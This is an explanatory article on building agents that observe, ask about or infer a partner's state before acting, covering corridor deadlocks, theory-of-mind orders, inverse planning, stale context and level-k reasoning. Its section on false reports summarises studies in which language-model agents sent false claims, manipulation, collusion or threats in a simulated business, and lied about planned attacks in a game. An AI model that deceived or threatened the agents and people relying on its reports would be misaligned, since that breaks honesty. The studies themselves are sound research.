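# Designing AI agents that take account of another agent's state, and pause to review and revise, before they act

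## What it means to take account of another agent before acting

An agent is a system, such as a robot, a program or a person, that observes its surroundings and chooses actions toward a goal. When several agents share an environment, the right action for one often depends on what another is about to do. Designers of artificial agents therefore face the question of whether an agent can find out another agent's state, pause before carrying out its plan, check the plan against what it found, and revise it or give way before acting. Researchers in robotics, distributed computing, the philosophy of action and, more recently, language models have studied parts of this question.

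Two delivery robots approaching opposite ends of a corridor too narrow for both illustrate most of what it means to take account of another agent. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) uses nearly this set-up as a basic test. The robots have no room to dodge, so each must decide before it enters or be ready to back out. A longer corridor makes the test harder because the robots must stay coordinated over a greater distance. *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Singh and colleagues, 2025) defines this kind of conflict more generally. It exists when every route one robot would prefer overlaps, for longer than some minimum time, with every route the other would prefer. The conflict disappears if either robot has an equally good way round; otherwise, one of them must depart from its best plan.

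The problem is messier on real sidewalks. On August 31, 2026, a cluster of Coco delivery robots clogged a sidewalk in Chicago. According to ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026), the company blamed an error that made several robots reroute simultaneously as they left their station.

For one robot in the corridor, call it A, the whole procedure runs as follows. B is the robot at the far end.

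1. Find out the partner's state. The partner is the other agent, human or artificial, whose state A takes into account, whether or not their goals agree. A's camera shows B rolling toward the corridor.
2. Predict the partner's move. A uses its partner model, a stored description of B that serves to predict or evaluate B, and expects B to enter within two seconds.
3. Draft an action. A selects "enter now" but does not yet carry it out.
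4. Decide whether to pause. A pause is a deliberate delay between the draft action and commitment, which A can use to gather information, review the draft or let B move.
5. Review the draft, then revise it or yield. Here A checks "enter now" against a stated criterion, say "never two robots in the corridor", and keeps, changes or drops it.
6. Commit. Commitment is the point after which A can no longer withdraw the action without cost. In the corridor it comes at the entrance, since backing out takes time.
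7. Learn from the result. If B turned off before the corridor, A's partner model needs correcting.

An agent can predict its partner's move at different depths, and its theory-of-mind order is how many layers deep it reasons about the partner's reasoning. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines these orders with a value function $Q$, which gives the total reward an agent can expect after an action, where a reward is a number that scores an outcome. An order-0 agent in situation $s$ picks the action $a$ with the highest $Q(s,a)$ and treats its partner as part of the environment. An order-1 agent first predicts $\hat a$, the action an order-0 partner would pick, and then chooses the $a$ that maximises $Q(s,\hat a,a)$. An order-2 agent does the same with the $\hat a$ of an order-1 partner, and higher orders follow the same pattern.

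Suppose that entering looks best to any robot that ignores the other. An order-0 robot ignores the other, so it enters. An order-1 robot predicts that the other will enter, so it waits. An order-2 robot predicts that the other will wait, so it enters. If two order-1 robots meet, each waits for the other and neither can proceed, which is called a deadlock.

The pair lacks symmetry breaking, which is any rule, signal or random choice that makes otherwise identical agents act differently. A coin toss can break the symmetry, and so can a chance difference in position. In *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments* (2026), six small wheeled robots crossed paths in two runs without exchanging messages. Their starting points differed between runs by at most 2.5 centimetres, but the robot that passed first in one run passed last in the other. Robots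 that can exchange messages may instead hold an announcement round, in which each states its intentions once before any of them commits.

### What there is to know about a partner

A partner's state is everything about the partner that bears on the agent's choice. Chandra and colleagues divide it into visible parameters, such as position and velocity, and hidden ones, such as preferred speed and heading. In their formal model, a robot observes all of its own state but only the visible part of its neighbours' states. A finer division helps when designing an agent, because different parts of the state require different evidence.

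Another agent's visible activity is the easy part of its state to take into account, because a camera or laser scanner can detect it. Errors come from the sensor's limits, such as a blind corner or a reading that is half a second old.

B's resources include its battery charge, its load and the free space behind it for reversing. A may be able to see the load and the space, but it can't see the charge and depends on B to report it. If a low battery gives an agent priority, B's operator has a motive to program B to under-report its charge.

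B's knowledge includes, for instance, whether it has detected A. A cannot tell this by looking at B, so it has to work out what B's sensors could have picked up from B's position, or send a message and wait for an acknowledgement.

An agent's goal is hard to infer from its movement because the same movement can serve many goals. *Commitments and conventions*, a 1993 review article by Jennings, describes a robot that sees another heading for exit 2, concludes that it will leave that way, and therefore takes exit 1. The other robot was only going to exit 2 to pick something up and meant to leave by exit 1, so both arrive at the same door. The first robot observed the movement correctly but inferred the wrong goal from it. Watching the other robot for longer, or asking which exit it planned to use, would have helped.

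The partner's welfare, meaning how well or badly things go for it, matters most clearly when the partner is a person. Someone on crutches may be able to back out of a corridor, but with discomfort that a robot would not feel. Sensor readings cannot determine how much that discomfort should count. What the person says and chooses is part of the evidence, but someone still has to judge what counts as harm.

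Huhns and Stephens, in *Multiagent Systems and Societies of Agents*, say that successful cooperation typically requires each agent to maintain a model of the others. This model can be very simple. In the corridor, B's position, speed and likely destination may be enough, and every further detail takes time to fill in and can be wrong.

### Yielding, deference and slowness

Yielding means letting the partner act first or take the contested resource, while deference means letting the partner's judgment settle the choice. The two often coincide, but either can easily occur without the other. If A asks B who should go first, B answers that A should, and A drives through, A has deferred without yielding. If A notices that B is carrying hot food and waits without asking, it has yielded on its own judgment. Yielding delays the agent's use of the corridor by some seconds, while deferring makes its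 decision depend on the partner's mistakes as well as the partner's knowledge.

Neither taking account of another agent nor pausing to review is the same as being slow, though a slow robot can look considerate from outside. *FASTFUNNELS* (2026), a paper on moving robots quickly through tight spaces, attributes the slowness of many multi-robot systems in such spaces to deadlock, in which robots stall while trying to stay safe. Chandra and colleagues instead describe two people at a doorway, one of whom slows just enough for the other to pass and otherwise keeps close to a preferred pace. The six wheeled robots did something similar. Each slowed down or sped up around a nominal 0.2 metres per second during an encounter, then gradually returned to that speed after crossing. Unlike a general habit of moving slowly, this kind of slowing depends on the partner and ends when the partner has gone.

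### Where a draft action can sit

Whether an agent can hold a draft depends on how it produces actions. A policy is a rule that maps what an agent has observed to an action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) presents reinforcement learning as a framework for sequential decisions with uncertainty and delayed consequences. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by reward. The designer specifies what earns reward, and training adjusts the policy to collect more of it. Usually a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 shrinks rewards that arrive later. At $\gamma = 0.99$ per second, a ten-second wait reduces the value of a delivery by just under a tenth, so the discount already penalizes waiting.

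The simplest trained policy is a reflex. It converts a camera image, for example, directly into wheel speeds, with no obvious place for the designer to hold the action and check it.

A language model is a program that continues text. It becomes an agent when other software runs it in a loop, describing the surroundings to it in words and turning some of what it writes into action. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) separates internal actions, such as reasoning and looking things up in memory, from external actions, which affect the world. In each cycle, the agent can propose candidate actions, evaluate them, and then select one or reject them all and propose again. A candidate in working memory is a draft action because nothing has happened yet outside the agent.

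An agent can have a place to store a draft without having a step that reviews it. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* says that ReAct, an influential early design, reasons once and then acts, with no evaluation or selection stage. The paper found in 2023 that most agents still proposed a single action.

Robots can work this way too. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a model that writes its next step in words, such as picking up a tennis ball with the left hand, before it produces the movement. Turning this on improved progress on long tasks and let people anticipate what the robot would do by reading the text. *ThinkingVLA* (2026), which describes another robot model that reasons before it moves, reports that writing out the full chain of reasoning adds latency and suggests doing so only for complex or uncertain steps.

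The designer has to add a separate mechanism to a reflex policy. One candidate is a shield, which *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as a function $\nabla$ that assigns to each situation $s$ a set of allowed actions $\nabla(s)$. If the policy's choice $\pi(s)$ is in that set, the agent takes it. Otherwise the agent takes an allowed action instead, which in that system is the one with the highest learned value. A designer could make the set depend on the partner, so that it excludes "enter" whenever B is inside the corridor. The shield would then review A's draft action but would not gather any new information.

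*Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation* (2025) instead lets a learned policy control the robots by default and uses a set of triggers to detect problems, such as a robot that has made no progress toward its next waypoint within a time budget. A trigger hands the robots involved to a planner that reorders them. Because this review happens after a problem has begun, it helps the robots recover but comes too late to keep A out of the corridor.

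The line between reflex and deliberation is not always clear, however. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The network writes no text and has no explicit model of its world. Yet simple classifiers trained on its internal activity could identify the moves it was planning, including cases where it dropped an attractive but impossible route for a longer one. Altering the internal plan changed the network's behaviour. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that a network of the same type sometimes paced in circles without touching a box, apparently to gain time for planning.

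Pausing for others can also emerge from training. The four-legged robots in *Asymmetric physics enables efficient learning in quadrupedal robot swarms* (2026) learned to yield to the right and to wait in open space before narrow passages, although their training objective had no term for coordinating turns. But without probing the network, the designer of such a policy has no readable draft to review and no place to apply their own criterion.

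### Commitments and conventions

The idea that an agent should hold a plan and reopen it only on certain grounds is older than any of these systems. Bratman (1987), a philosopher of action, treated intentions as elements of partial plans, which organise a person's activity over time and coordinate it with other people's. A plan to attend a two o'clock meeting settles what the person will do at two, raises the question of how to get there, and rules out conflicting options. Bratman's *Rational Planning Agency* describes these roles of plans as a way of fitting practical thinking to limited resources.

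Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned this into a design for machines. They reasoned that the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine its deliberation, so plans should be stable. Plans must also be revocable, because the agent makes them without knowing everything. The design therefore has a filter that discards options incompatible with existing plans, and an override that lists the conditions under which an incompatible option is considered anyway. The override can err by reopening a plan that deliberation then leaves unchanged, or by failing to reopen one that deliberation would have changed.

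Jennings extended the scheme to groups of agents, arguing that coordination rests on commitments and conventions. A commitment here is a pledge to undertake a course of action, not the point of no return in the procedure above. Pledges let other agents plan, so if A has pledged to wait, B can enter the corridor. A convention is a policy for when an agent should reconsider its pledges and what it should do then. Under one sample convention, an agent drops a pledge once it has fulfilled it, can no longer fulfil it, or has lost the reason for it. The agent must then inform everyone whose plans depend strongly on an abandoned pledge, and those whose plans depend on it less only if the communication channel has room. In the corridor, a robot that stops waiting because a customer cancelled the order must tell its partner before it moves.

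Jennings went further and proposed that all coordination mechanisms reduce to commitments and conventions. He supports this mostly by taking approaches that never mention pledges, such as fixed organisational roles and centrally made plans, and restating them in his own terms. This shows that his terms are flexible, but it is weaker evidence that every coordinating agent contains something that works as a pledge. The four-legged robots that learned to keep right are hard to reconcile with that claim. The scheme works better as a checklist, because designers who use it must state when an agent should reopen its plan and whom it should then tell.

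### What a successful design must show

A robot can behave well in a corridor by luck. Designers of an agent that takes account of a partner therefore have to show that the partner's state changes the agent's action, that the change improves the action, and that the improvement is worth the delay.

Behaviour alone rarely proves that the partner's state had any effect. In an example Jennings borrows from the philosopher John Searle, people in a park run to the same tree because of a sudden downpour, and dancers run to the same tree because the choreography calls for it. The movements match, but only the dancers are coordinating. Jennings concludes that one has to examine the agents' mental states. With artificial agents, one can also test for the effect more directly by rerunning the same situation and changing only the partner. If A waits at the entrance whether B is approaching, parked or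 absent, A merely has a habit of waiting.

A claim that a change is an improvement should state what is measured and for whom, such as total delivery time, B's delivery time, or the safety of a pedestrian. Responding to another agent does not guarantee improvement. The robot that switched to exit 1 was responding to its partner. In an example from Mu and colleagues, two drivers who meet on a narrow road also respond to each other, but they swerve to the same side and collide. Improvement should be measured against what the same agents would have achieved had they ignored each other.

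Some of the older evidence on delay favours not reviewing at all. Jennings reports experiments by Kinny and Georgeff in which "bold" agents, which never reconsidered their plans, outperformed agents slightly more open to reconsideration, which outperformed "cautious" ones. This held at every rate of environmental change tested. Jennings adds that elaborate conventions are more valuable where the world changes quickly and unpredictably, so the result is stronger evidence against indiscriminate review than against review in general.

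As a rough calculation, suppose a check in the corridor takes three seconds and backing out of a head-on meeting takes forty. If the check always reveals an oncoming robot in time to avoid the meeting, it saves time on average whenever the chance of a meeting exceeds 3/40, or 7.5%. If it catches only half of the oncoming robots, the threshold doubles to 15%, and it rises further if other robots are queuing behind A.

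## Finding out the other agent's state by watching, asking or inferring

The three-second check at the corridor entrance is worthwhile only if it gives A correct information about B. A can get this by watching B, asking B, or inferring what B wants from how B moves.

A can watch the visible parts of B's state. This needs no cooperation, so it also works when B is a pedestrian or a competitor's robot. A can ask about hidden parts, such as B's battery charge, if the two share a channel, B answers before A has to commit, and A has some reason to believe the answer. Inference is mainly useful for working out B's goals when B can't answer or A can't trust B's answer. It takes computation and yields only a probability.

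An agent can also combine watching, asking and inferring. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a kitchen robot whose user asks for a quick Italian dinner and puts water on to boil. The robot fetches pasta, but several pasta dishes are still possible, so it asks whether the user wants red or white sauce. Under the paper's method, BALI, the robot asks a question only when the expected information outweighs the disruption of interrupting. BALI made significantly fewer mistakes than the methods it was compared with.

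### Working backwards from moves to goals

Ordinary planning starts from a goal and finds actions that reach it. Inverse planning starts from the actions and looks for goals that would explain them, an approach that *Who Knows What* (2026) traces to work by Baker and colleagues in 2009. It assumes that the partner acts sensibly toward some goal, then applies Bayes' rule, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence:

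$$P(g \mid a_1,\dots,a_t) \propto P(g)\prod_{i=1}^{t} P(a_i \mid g, s_{i-1})$$

Here $P(g)$ is the probability that A gave to goal $g$ before watching. Each factor in the product is the probability that a partner with that goal would make the observed move $a_i$ in situation $s_{i-1}$. "Sensibly" usually means that better moves are more likely, but not certain:

$$P(a \mid g, s) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q_g(s,a)\big)$$

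$Q_g(s,a)$ is the value of a move to a partner that wants $g$, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the partner picks the best move. At $\beta = 0$, the partner moves at random.

Suppose B is in an open hall and A considers two possible goals for B. B may want to cross the corridor, whose entrance is straight ahead, or to reach a charging dock three steps ahead and two to the left. Each step has a penalty of 1, $\beta$ is 1, and B moves either forward or left.

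If B wants to cross, a step to the left wastes two steps, because B has to come back. The formula gives "forward" a probability of $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 0.88, and "left" 0.12. If B wants the dock, it has to step both forward and left, in any order, so each has a probability of 0.5 until B draws level with the dock.

A starts at even odds and sees B take three steps forward. The likelihoods are $0.88^3 = 0.68$ for crossing and $0.5^3 = 0.125$ for the dock, so the probability of crossing rises to $0.68/(0.68+0.125)$, about 85%. B is now level with the dock, so its next move is far more informative. A fourth step forward would raise the probability of crossing to 98%. A step to the left would lower it to 43%, which only slightly favours the dock because the three earlier steps still count.

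The result also depends on the starting probabilities. If B had reported a low battery, A might have started with an 80% probability for the dock, and the same three steps would have brought the probability of crossing to only 58%.

### Having a language model write the partner model

For the corridor, a designer can write down the two goals and a few step costs in advance. A home or a street has far more possible goals, and its rules may be new to the agent. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes LIRAS, a system in which a language model writes the partner model for each situation. LIRAS works in four steps.

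1. A language model reads a description of the situation and writes an environment model in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. The model lists the kinds of objects, the facts that can hold and what each action changes.
2. The language model then writes an agent model, which lists the goals, beliefs and costs the observed agent might have and what that agent can see.
3. The same model, which also accepts images, converts video frames into symbolic situations, one grid cell at a time. LIRAS works out the actions from the changes between frames.
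4. A conventional program runs inverse planning on the result, using a choice formula like the one above.

One test of LIRAS shows why the written rules matter. A player in a maze collects coloured keys that open doors on the way to one of four gems. The player walks up a few steps and turns right, passing up some closer blue keys on the left. If each key works only once, people watching judge that the player wants gem B, since a player after any other gem would have taken the closer keys. If keys are reusable, the single blue key on the right opens both doors on the way to gem A, and people rate A and B about equally likely. LIRAS made the same shift, but the language models that answered directly still favoured B.

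Ying and colleagues compared the system's estimates with human judgments. When the task was to infer from a student's path which food truck the student wanted, the correlation was 0.75 for LIRAS and 0.45 for OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model of the time. On some other tasks o3 did as well or slightly better. The researchers also tested a version that kept the models LIRAS had written but had the language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, estimate the answer instead of running the Bayesian calculation. The correlation on the food-truck task fell to 0.19, so most of the benefit came from the calculation, though later language models may need it less.

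Inferences that agree with people's judgments can also be wrong about the partner, and A needs correct ones. LIRAS worked only on grids and required explicit rules. According to its designers, it could not yet handle competitive settings well.

A design that needs less computation keeps Bayes' rule and has the language model supply the likelihoods. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), a robot and a person built a structure from coloured pieces. Each had a private picture of how the structure should look from their own side. For each of four possible human targets, GPT-5.4 nano predicted what the person would do and compared that with what the person had done. Teams needed 5.2 steps on average with this inference and 6.4 without it. Only five people took part, all graduate students, so the difference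 is suggestive at best.

### A test of watching, sharing and predicting

In *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026) measured separately what different kinds of information about a partner contribute. A robot and a simulated human shared household tasks, such as moving plates from a dining table to the kitchen, in simulated multi-room homes. A separate copy of the same language-model planner controlled each agent. Both knew the task and the layout of the house but had to find the objects. They exchanged no plans, intentions or task messages. Only the human could clean, fill, pour or switch things on and off, so some tasks required both agents.

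The researchers turned three features on and off:

- **Partner's state:** while the two were in the same room, each agent received a short description of the other's visible activity, such as walking in the hallway or picking up an apple. Otherwise it learned only that the other was acting in another room.
- **Object knowledge:** when the agents met in a room, the system merged their records of where objects were and what condition they were in. The merged record did not show which agent had contributed what.
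- **Prediction:** before choosing its own action, the planner had to name the partner's next one.

The eight combinations in this 2×2×2 design, each tested with four planners, gave 32 runs, all on the same 1,000 tasks. The table shows each feature's effect when the other two were off. Wasted effort is the share of actions that were unnecessary rearrangements.

| Planner | Wasted effort, without → with partner's state | Simulation steps, without → with object knowledge | Tasks completed, without → with prediction |
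|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.3% → 58.5% | 4,214 → 4,914 | 60.9% → 55.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (compressed to 4 bits) | 39.4% → 36.5% | 3,056 → 3,041 | 76.0% → 72.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 44.3% → 33.0% | 4,118 → 3,081 | 80.4% → 76.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2% → 28.1% | 3,857 → 2,951 | 82.3% → 75.2% |

Seeing the partner's state reduced wasted effort for every planner, most of all for the two strongest. An agent that can see its partner picking up the apple has no reason to fetch it. Shared object knowledge mostly reduced searching, cutting simulation steps by 25% for Gemini and 23% for DeepSeek, with little change in how many tasks they completed.

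The same object knowledge harmed the weakest planner, Llama 8B. It completed 54.3% of tasks with object knowledge alone, its worst result, and 62.3% when it also had the partner's state, its best. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that the small model could not tell that its partner had caused the changes in its record. They did not test this explanation, but labelling each shared item with its source would be an easy precaution.

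Knowing the house better did not remove a planner's need to know about its partner. When the researchers gave the two Llama planners a complete and current map of every object, 94% of the wasted effort remained for the 8B model and 86% for the 70B. Most of the duplicated work therefore came from poor coordination.

Most surprisingly, requiring a prediction lowered the success rate in fifteen of sixteen comparisons, across four planners and four combinations of the other features. The drops ranged from 2.1 to 7.1 percentage points, even though the planners mentioned their partners far more often. The exception, Llama 8B with object knowledge alone, improved by less than the statistical error. Wasted effort usually fell at the same time, which fits the researchers' explanation that agents left jobs undone because they expected their partners to do them.

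The predictions were also poor. Under lenient scoring, which also accepted the partner's current action, the best planner named the right type of action about 56% of the time. When only the next action counted, the best figure was 35%, and a complete map of the house raised it to only 46%. DeepSeek's penalty for predicting shrank from 7.1 points with no shared information to 2.4 with both kinds, while its robot's prediction accuracy rose from 28% to 49% on the lenient score.

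This is evidence against acting on a single guess about the partner's next move, but much weaker evidence against inverse planning. Both household agents knew the task, so neither had a hidden goal to discover, and the planner committed to one answer instead of keeping probabilities over several. In the construction game, where goal inference seemed to help, neither picture alone specified the structure.

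The study also cannot show how well watching works with real sensors, because the description of the partner came from the simulator's logs without any error. The description left out internal states, such as what the partner believed, wanted or needed. Including it also gave each agent whatever its partner could see at that moment, so part of the gain may come from seeing more of the environment. The prediction runs used longer prompts, each configuration ran only once, and all four planners are well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

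### Observations that have gone stale

An accurate reading becomes wrong when the partner's state changes. If B travels at one metre per second, a half-second-old reading of its position is off by half a metre, which A can allow for. The problem is worse for language-model agents because earlier readings stay in their context, the text that the model receives at every step, without any sign that the world has changed since.

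*When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) defines an observation as stale when it is still in the context but no longer matches what a fresh reading would return. In the paper's example, an agent reads that a shop ships orders of $100 or more for free. Someone then lowers the threshold to $50, but the agent still tells a customer with a $60 order that shipping is extra.

Researchers built 40 question-answering tasks in which a file changed immediately after the agent had read it. When the old version stayed in the agent's context, Claude Sonnet 5 answered 20 correctly, GLM 5.2 answered 15 and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 24. All three answered all 40 correctly when no file changed. A one-line alert that the file had changed raised the scores only to 26, 23 and 31. The researchers' system, Concord, links each reading to its source. If the source changes slightly, Concord overwrites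 the old reading, but if the change is large, it removes the reading and makes the agent read the source again. With Concord, all three models answered all 40 correctly.

Every task contained a badly timed change, so these scores don't measure how often stale readings cause trouble in practice. Developers do run into related problems. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that the most frequently reported problems with memory and state were lost context (42 reports) and inconsistent shared state (36 reports).

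*CoAgent* (2026) lets an agent correct outdated information by reading it again or by getting a message from the system when something changes. Pedestrians don't send such messages, so an agent among people has to look again just before it commits to an action.

### False reports and feigned need

An up-to-date message can still be false. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,583 emails between language-model agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. The agents came from 13 models, and their instructions neither encouraged nor forbade deception. The researchers classed 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, meaning that they contained a false claim, manipulation, collusion or a threat. About 65% of the misaligned emails, or roughly one in twelve of all emails, made a false factual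 claim.

Most of these claims may not have been lies. The main classifier found no explicit intent to deceive in the reasoning summaries behind 131 false-claim emails, though summaries can leave such intent out. Poor record-keeping is a plausible alternative explanation. When agents sent claims that their tools could have settled, they had just checked all of them in only 15.5% of cases. Checking did not guarantee accuracy. The simulated bank's ledger contradicted all 137 false claims about payments, and in 73% of those cases the sender had read the ledger within the previous day. An agent that receives such a claim has to verify it whether the sender is dishonest or confused.

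Senders with low stock had 1.58 times the odds of sending a misaligned email. This association was weaker, and no longer statistically clear, when two other models classified the emails. If it holds, an agent's reports are least reliable when it has the most reason to claim need.

Agents sometimes make false statements about what they are about to do. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) had 20 agents running on gpt-5-mini announce whom they would attack next in a game about shared resources, then compared the announcements with the attacks. Agents made false announcements even without permission to lie, and explicit permission mainly added bluffs and diversions. When agents could see how truthful each neighbour had been, the share of games that ended with the shared resource exhausted fell from 13% to zero, but the amount of fighting hardly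 changed.

Whether an agent should expect honest reports depends largely on how much the sender would gain by lying. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) models an agent with no built-in honesty, which calculates the expected payoff of every possible report and sends the one with the highest. In the model, a report may be audited. Suppose B saves ten seconds by falsely claiming a low battery, and A's operator audits one claim in ten and reverses the gain whenever it finds a lie. The lie then saves B nine seconds on average before any penalty, so the penalty for a detected lie must exceed 90 seconds to make honesty the better choice.

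How a system uses agents' reports also affects whether they gain by misreporting. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) compared procedures that match agents to partners by their stated preferences. Agents that misstated their preferences got better matches under one procedure, the Boston mechanism, but few of them did under another, EADA.

Biologists study feigned need with the Sir Philip Sidney game, devised by John Maynard Smith. A beneficiary knows whether it is thirsty. A donor holds the only water and sees only whether the beneficiary signals for it. Giving the water away lowers the donor's chance of survival from 1 to $U$. With water the beneficiary is sure to survive. Without it, a thirsty beneficiary dies and one that isn't thirsty survives with probability $V$. The signal costs $c$, and each player counts the other's survival at a weight $r$. If the donor gives only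 when it sees a signal, a beneficiary that isn't thirsty gains by pretending whenever

$$(1-V) - r(1-U) > c$$

With $V = 0.8$, $U = 0.9$ and $r = 0.25$, the left side is 0.175, and a signal that costs less than this invites pretence. A radio message costs almost nothing, so a claim of need from a robot with much to gain is weak evidence unless A can check it. Számadó, Czégel and Zachar (2019), in *One problem, too many solutions*, warn that the standard formula for how costly an honest signal must be holds only if that cost doesn't depend on the sender's condition.

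Sometimes the donor doesn't need to know the beneficiary's state. In *Maynard Smith revisited*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025) trained reinforcement-learning agents on this game, and most pairs settled on giving the water without any signal. The experiment favoured that outcome, because the beneficiary was either always thirsty or never thirsty in each run, so there was no change to signal. Still, the strategy makes sense in the corridor. If yielding delays A by two seconds and usually saves B twenty, A can yield without checking B's battery.

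### Misread goals

Inverse planning can fail even when every observation is correct. The 98% in the worked example holds only if B has just two possible goals. If B is heading for a cupboard just short of the corridor entrance, it will take the same four steps forward, and A will wrongly be nearly certain that B is going to cross. The robot that misjudged its partner's exit in Jennings's example made this kind of mistake.

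A designer can add a catch-all goal under which every move is equally likely, and treat a rise in its probability as a sign that the listed goals are wrong. This detects a partner whose movements fit none of the listed goals, but not the trip to the cupboard, which fits "cross" perfectly until B stops. The agent can tell apart goals that predict the same moves only by asking or by observing more. In one case in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), a language model given a single move in a block-stacking puzzle rated every candidate goal equally likely. That answer was sensible, and more useful to an agent than a confident guess.

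A partner may also act less sensibly than the model assumes. If $\beta$ is 0.25, meaning B is much more erratic, four steps forward raise the probability of crossing to only 76%. An agent that assumes $\beta = 1$ will be overconfident about such a partner. Lowering $\beta$ doesn't help if the partner's errors are systematic. A robot that drives to where the dock appears on its outdated map is acting sensibly on a false belief, and A can explain the robot's path only with a partner model that includes beliefs as well as goals.

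An observer can misread a partner's goal if it leaves out one of the partner's reasons. For example, a person may take the long way round a room to avoid disturbing someone, but a model that counts only distance will look for a goal on the longer route. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) notes that standard tests of inverse planning typically leave out such social context. Its model adds costs that depend on the people's relationship, and uses a language model to supply some of its components.

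### What the partner gives away

Watching, asking and inferring also all expose something about the partner. A household robot that tracks what a person is doing monitors them in their own home, and an agent that reveals exactly how much it needs something may get a worse deal. Szlatincsán and colleagues recommend limiting observation to coarse descriptions such as "walking in the hallway". They also recommend processing these descriptions on the device without storing them, collecting them only when the robot and person are in the same room, and letting the person see them and switch them off.

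Messages allow finer control over how much an agent reveals. *Who Should Know What?* (2026), which studies trade between language-model agents, makes each agent's stock public but can withhold the other agent's preferences, reveal only their order, or reveal exact values. The order is enough to show that a one-for-one swap would suit both sides, but not which unequal trades the partner would accept. In the corridor, B could similarly say that it would prefer to go first without disclosing its charge, its cargo or its customer.

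Coarse reports protect privacy but are harder to verify. A can check "12% charge" against a log or an audit, but it can hardly check "I would prefer to go first". Coarse reports therefore work best between agents that have little to gain by misleading each other, such as two robots from the same fleet.

### Choosing a route

For a particular decision, a designer can have the agent go through these steps:

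1. Identify the fact about the partner that would change the draft action. If no such fact exists, skip the inquiry.
2. If a sensor can detect the fact, watch for it, and look again just before commitment if it could have changed in the meantime.
3. If no sensor can, ask for the least detailed answer that would settle the choice. Rely on the answer only if the partner gains little by misleading, or if the agent can check it.
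4. If asking is impossible or the answer is unreliable, infer. List the plausible goals, include a catch-all, and keep a probability for each instead of acting on the likeliest one straight away.
5. Wait for an observation that separates the remaining goals, such as B's fourth step, if one will arrive before commitment.
6. If the fact is still uncertain at that point, choose an action that would be acceptable whichever answer is true.

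## Predicting the other agent's move, and how deeply to reason

Knowing that B wants to cross the corridor doesn't tell A whether B will enter or wait. If B is watching A too, B's move depends on what it expects A to do, which may depend in turn on what A expects of B. Theory-of-mind orders stop this regress at a chosen depth. In a lightly simplified version of the definition by Mu and colleagues, a single rule covers every order above 0:

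$$\pi_i^{(k)}(s)=\arg\max_a Q\big(s,\ \pi_j^{(k-1)}(s),\ a\big)\qquad (k\ge 1)$$

Here $\pi_i^{(k)}(s)$ is the action that agent $i$, with partner $j$, picks in situation $s$ when it reasons at order $k$. The recursion ends at order 0, where the agent ignores its partner.

Suppose the corridor is wide enough for two lanes, and A and B meet head-on in the north lane. An order-0 robot stays in its lane because changing lanes takes time. An order-1 robot assumes its partner is inattentive and will keep coming, so it moves to the south lane. This works if the partner really is inattentive. But if both robots are order 1, both move south and face each other again, and the same reasoning then sends both back north.

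An order-2 robot expects the other to move over, so it stays in its lane. This works with an order-1 partner but fails with an order-0 partner, which also stays. With only two options, each extra order reverses the choice, so even-order robots stay and odd-order robots move over. The robots pass each other only if one order is even and the other is odd.

Behavioural economists call the same ladder level-k reasoning, which *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (2026) traces to work published in 1995 by Nagel and by Stahl and Wilson. The 11–20 game shows how reasoning too deeply can lower a player's score. In the standard version, two players each name a number from 11 to 20 and receive that amount, plus a bonus of 20 for naming exactly one less than the other player. A player who ignores the other names 20, an order-1 player names 19, and each higher order names one less. Against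 an order-1 partner, an order-2 player names 18 and receives 38. An order-3 player names 17 and receives only 17, less than the 20 it would have received by ignoring its partner.

*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) uses this game and three others to test language models against opponents of levels 0 to 9. In one condition the model reads a description of the opponent's depth of reasoning, and in the other it must infer that depth from only a sample of the opponent's past moves. An agent that meets strangers must work out how deeply its partner reasons and then reason exactly one step further.

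*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) distinguishes a static level, which a player picks once for the whole game, from a dynamic one. A designer who fixes an agent's reasoning level in advance is guessing what kind of partner it will meet.

### Pairs with matching and clashing orders

Mu and colleagues measured how much that bet matters. They built agents of orders 0, 1 and 2 on the language model LLaMA-3.3-70B, paired them in every combination, and ran each pair 30 times on each task. The agents could not exchange messages.

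The simplest task was a repeated matrix game with 15 rounds. Both agents chose A or B simultaneously, and each received 5 points if their choices differed and nothing otherwise, so each could earn at most 75 points. Depending on the version, an agent saw either only its partner's last choice or how often its partner had chosen each letter so far. Every game started from a failed round, because pairs that happened to coordinate at the start tended to stay coordinated.

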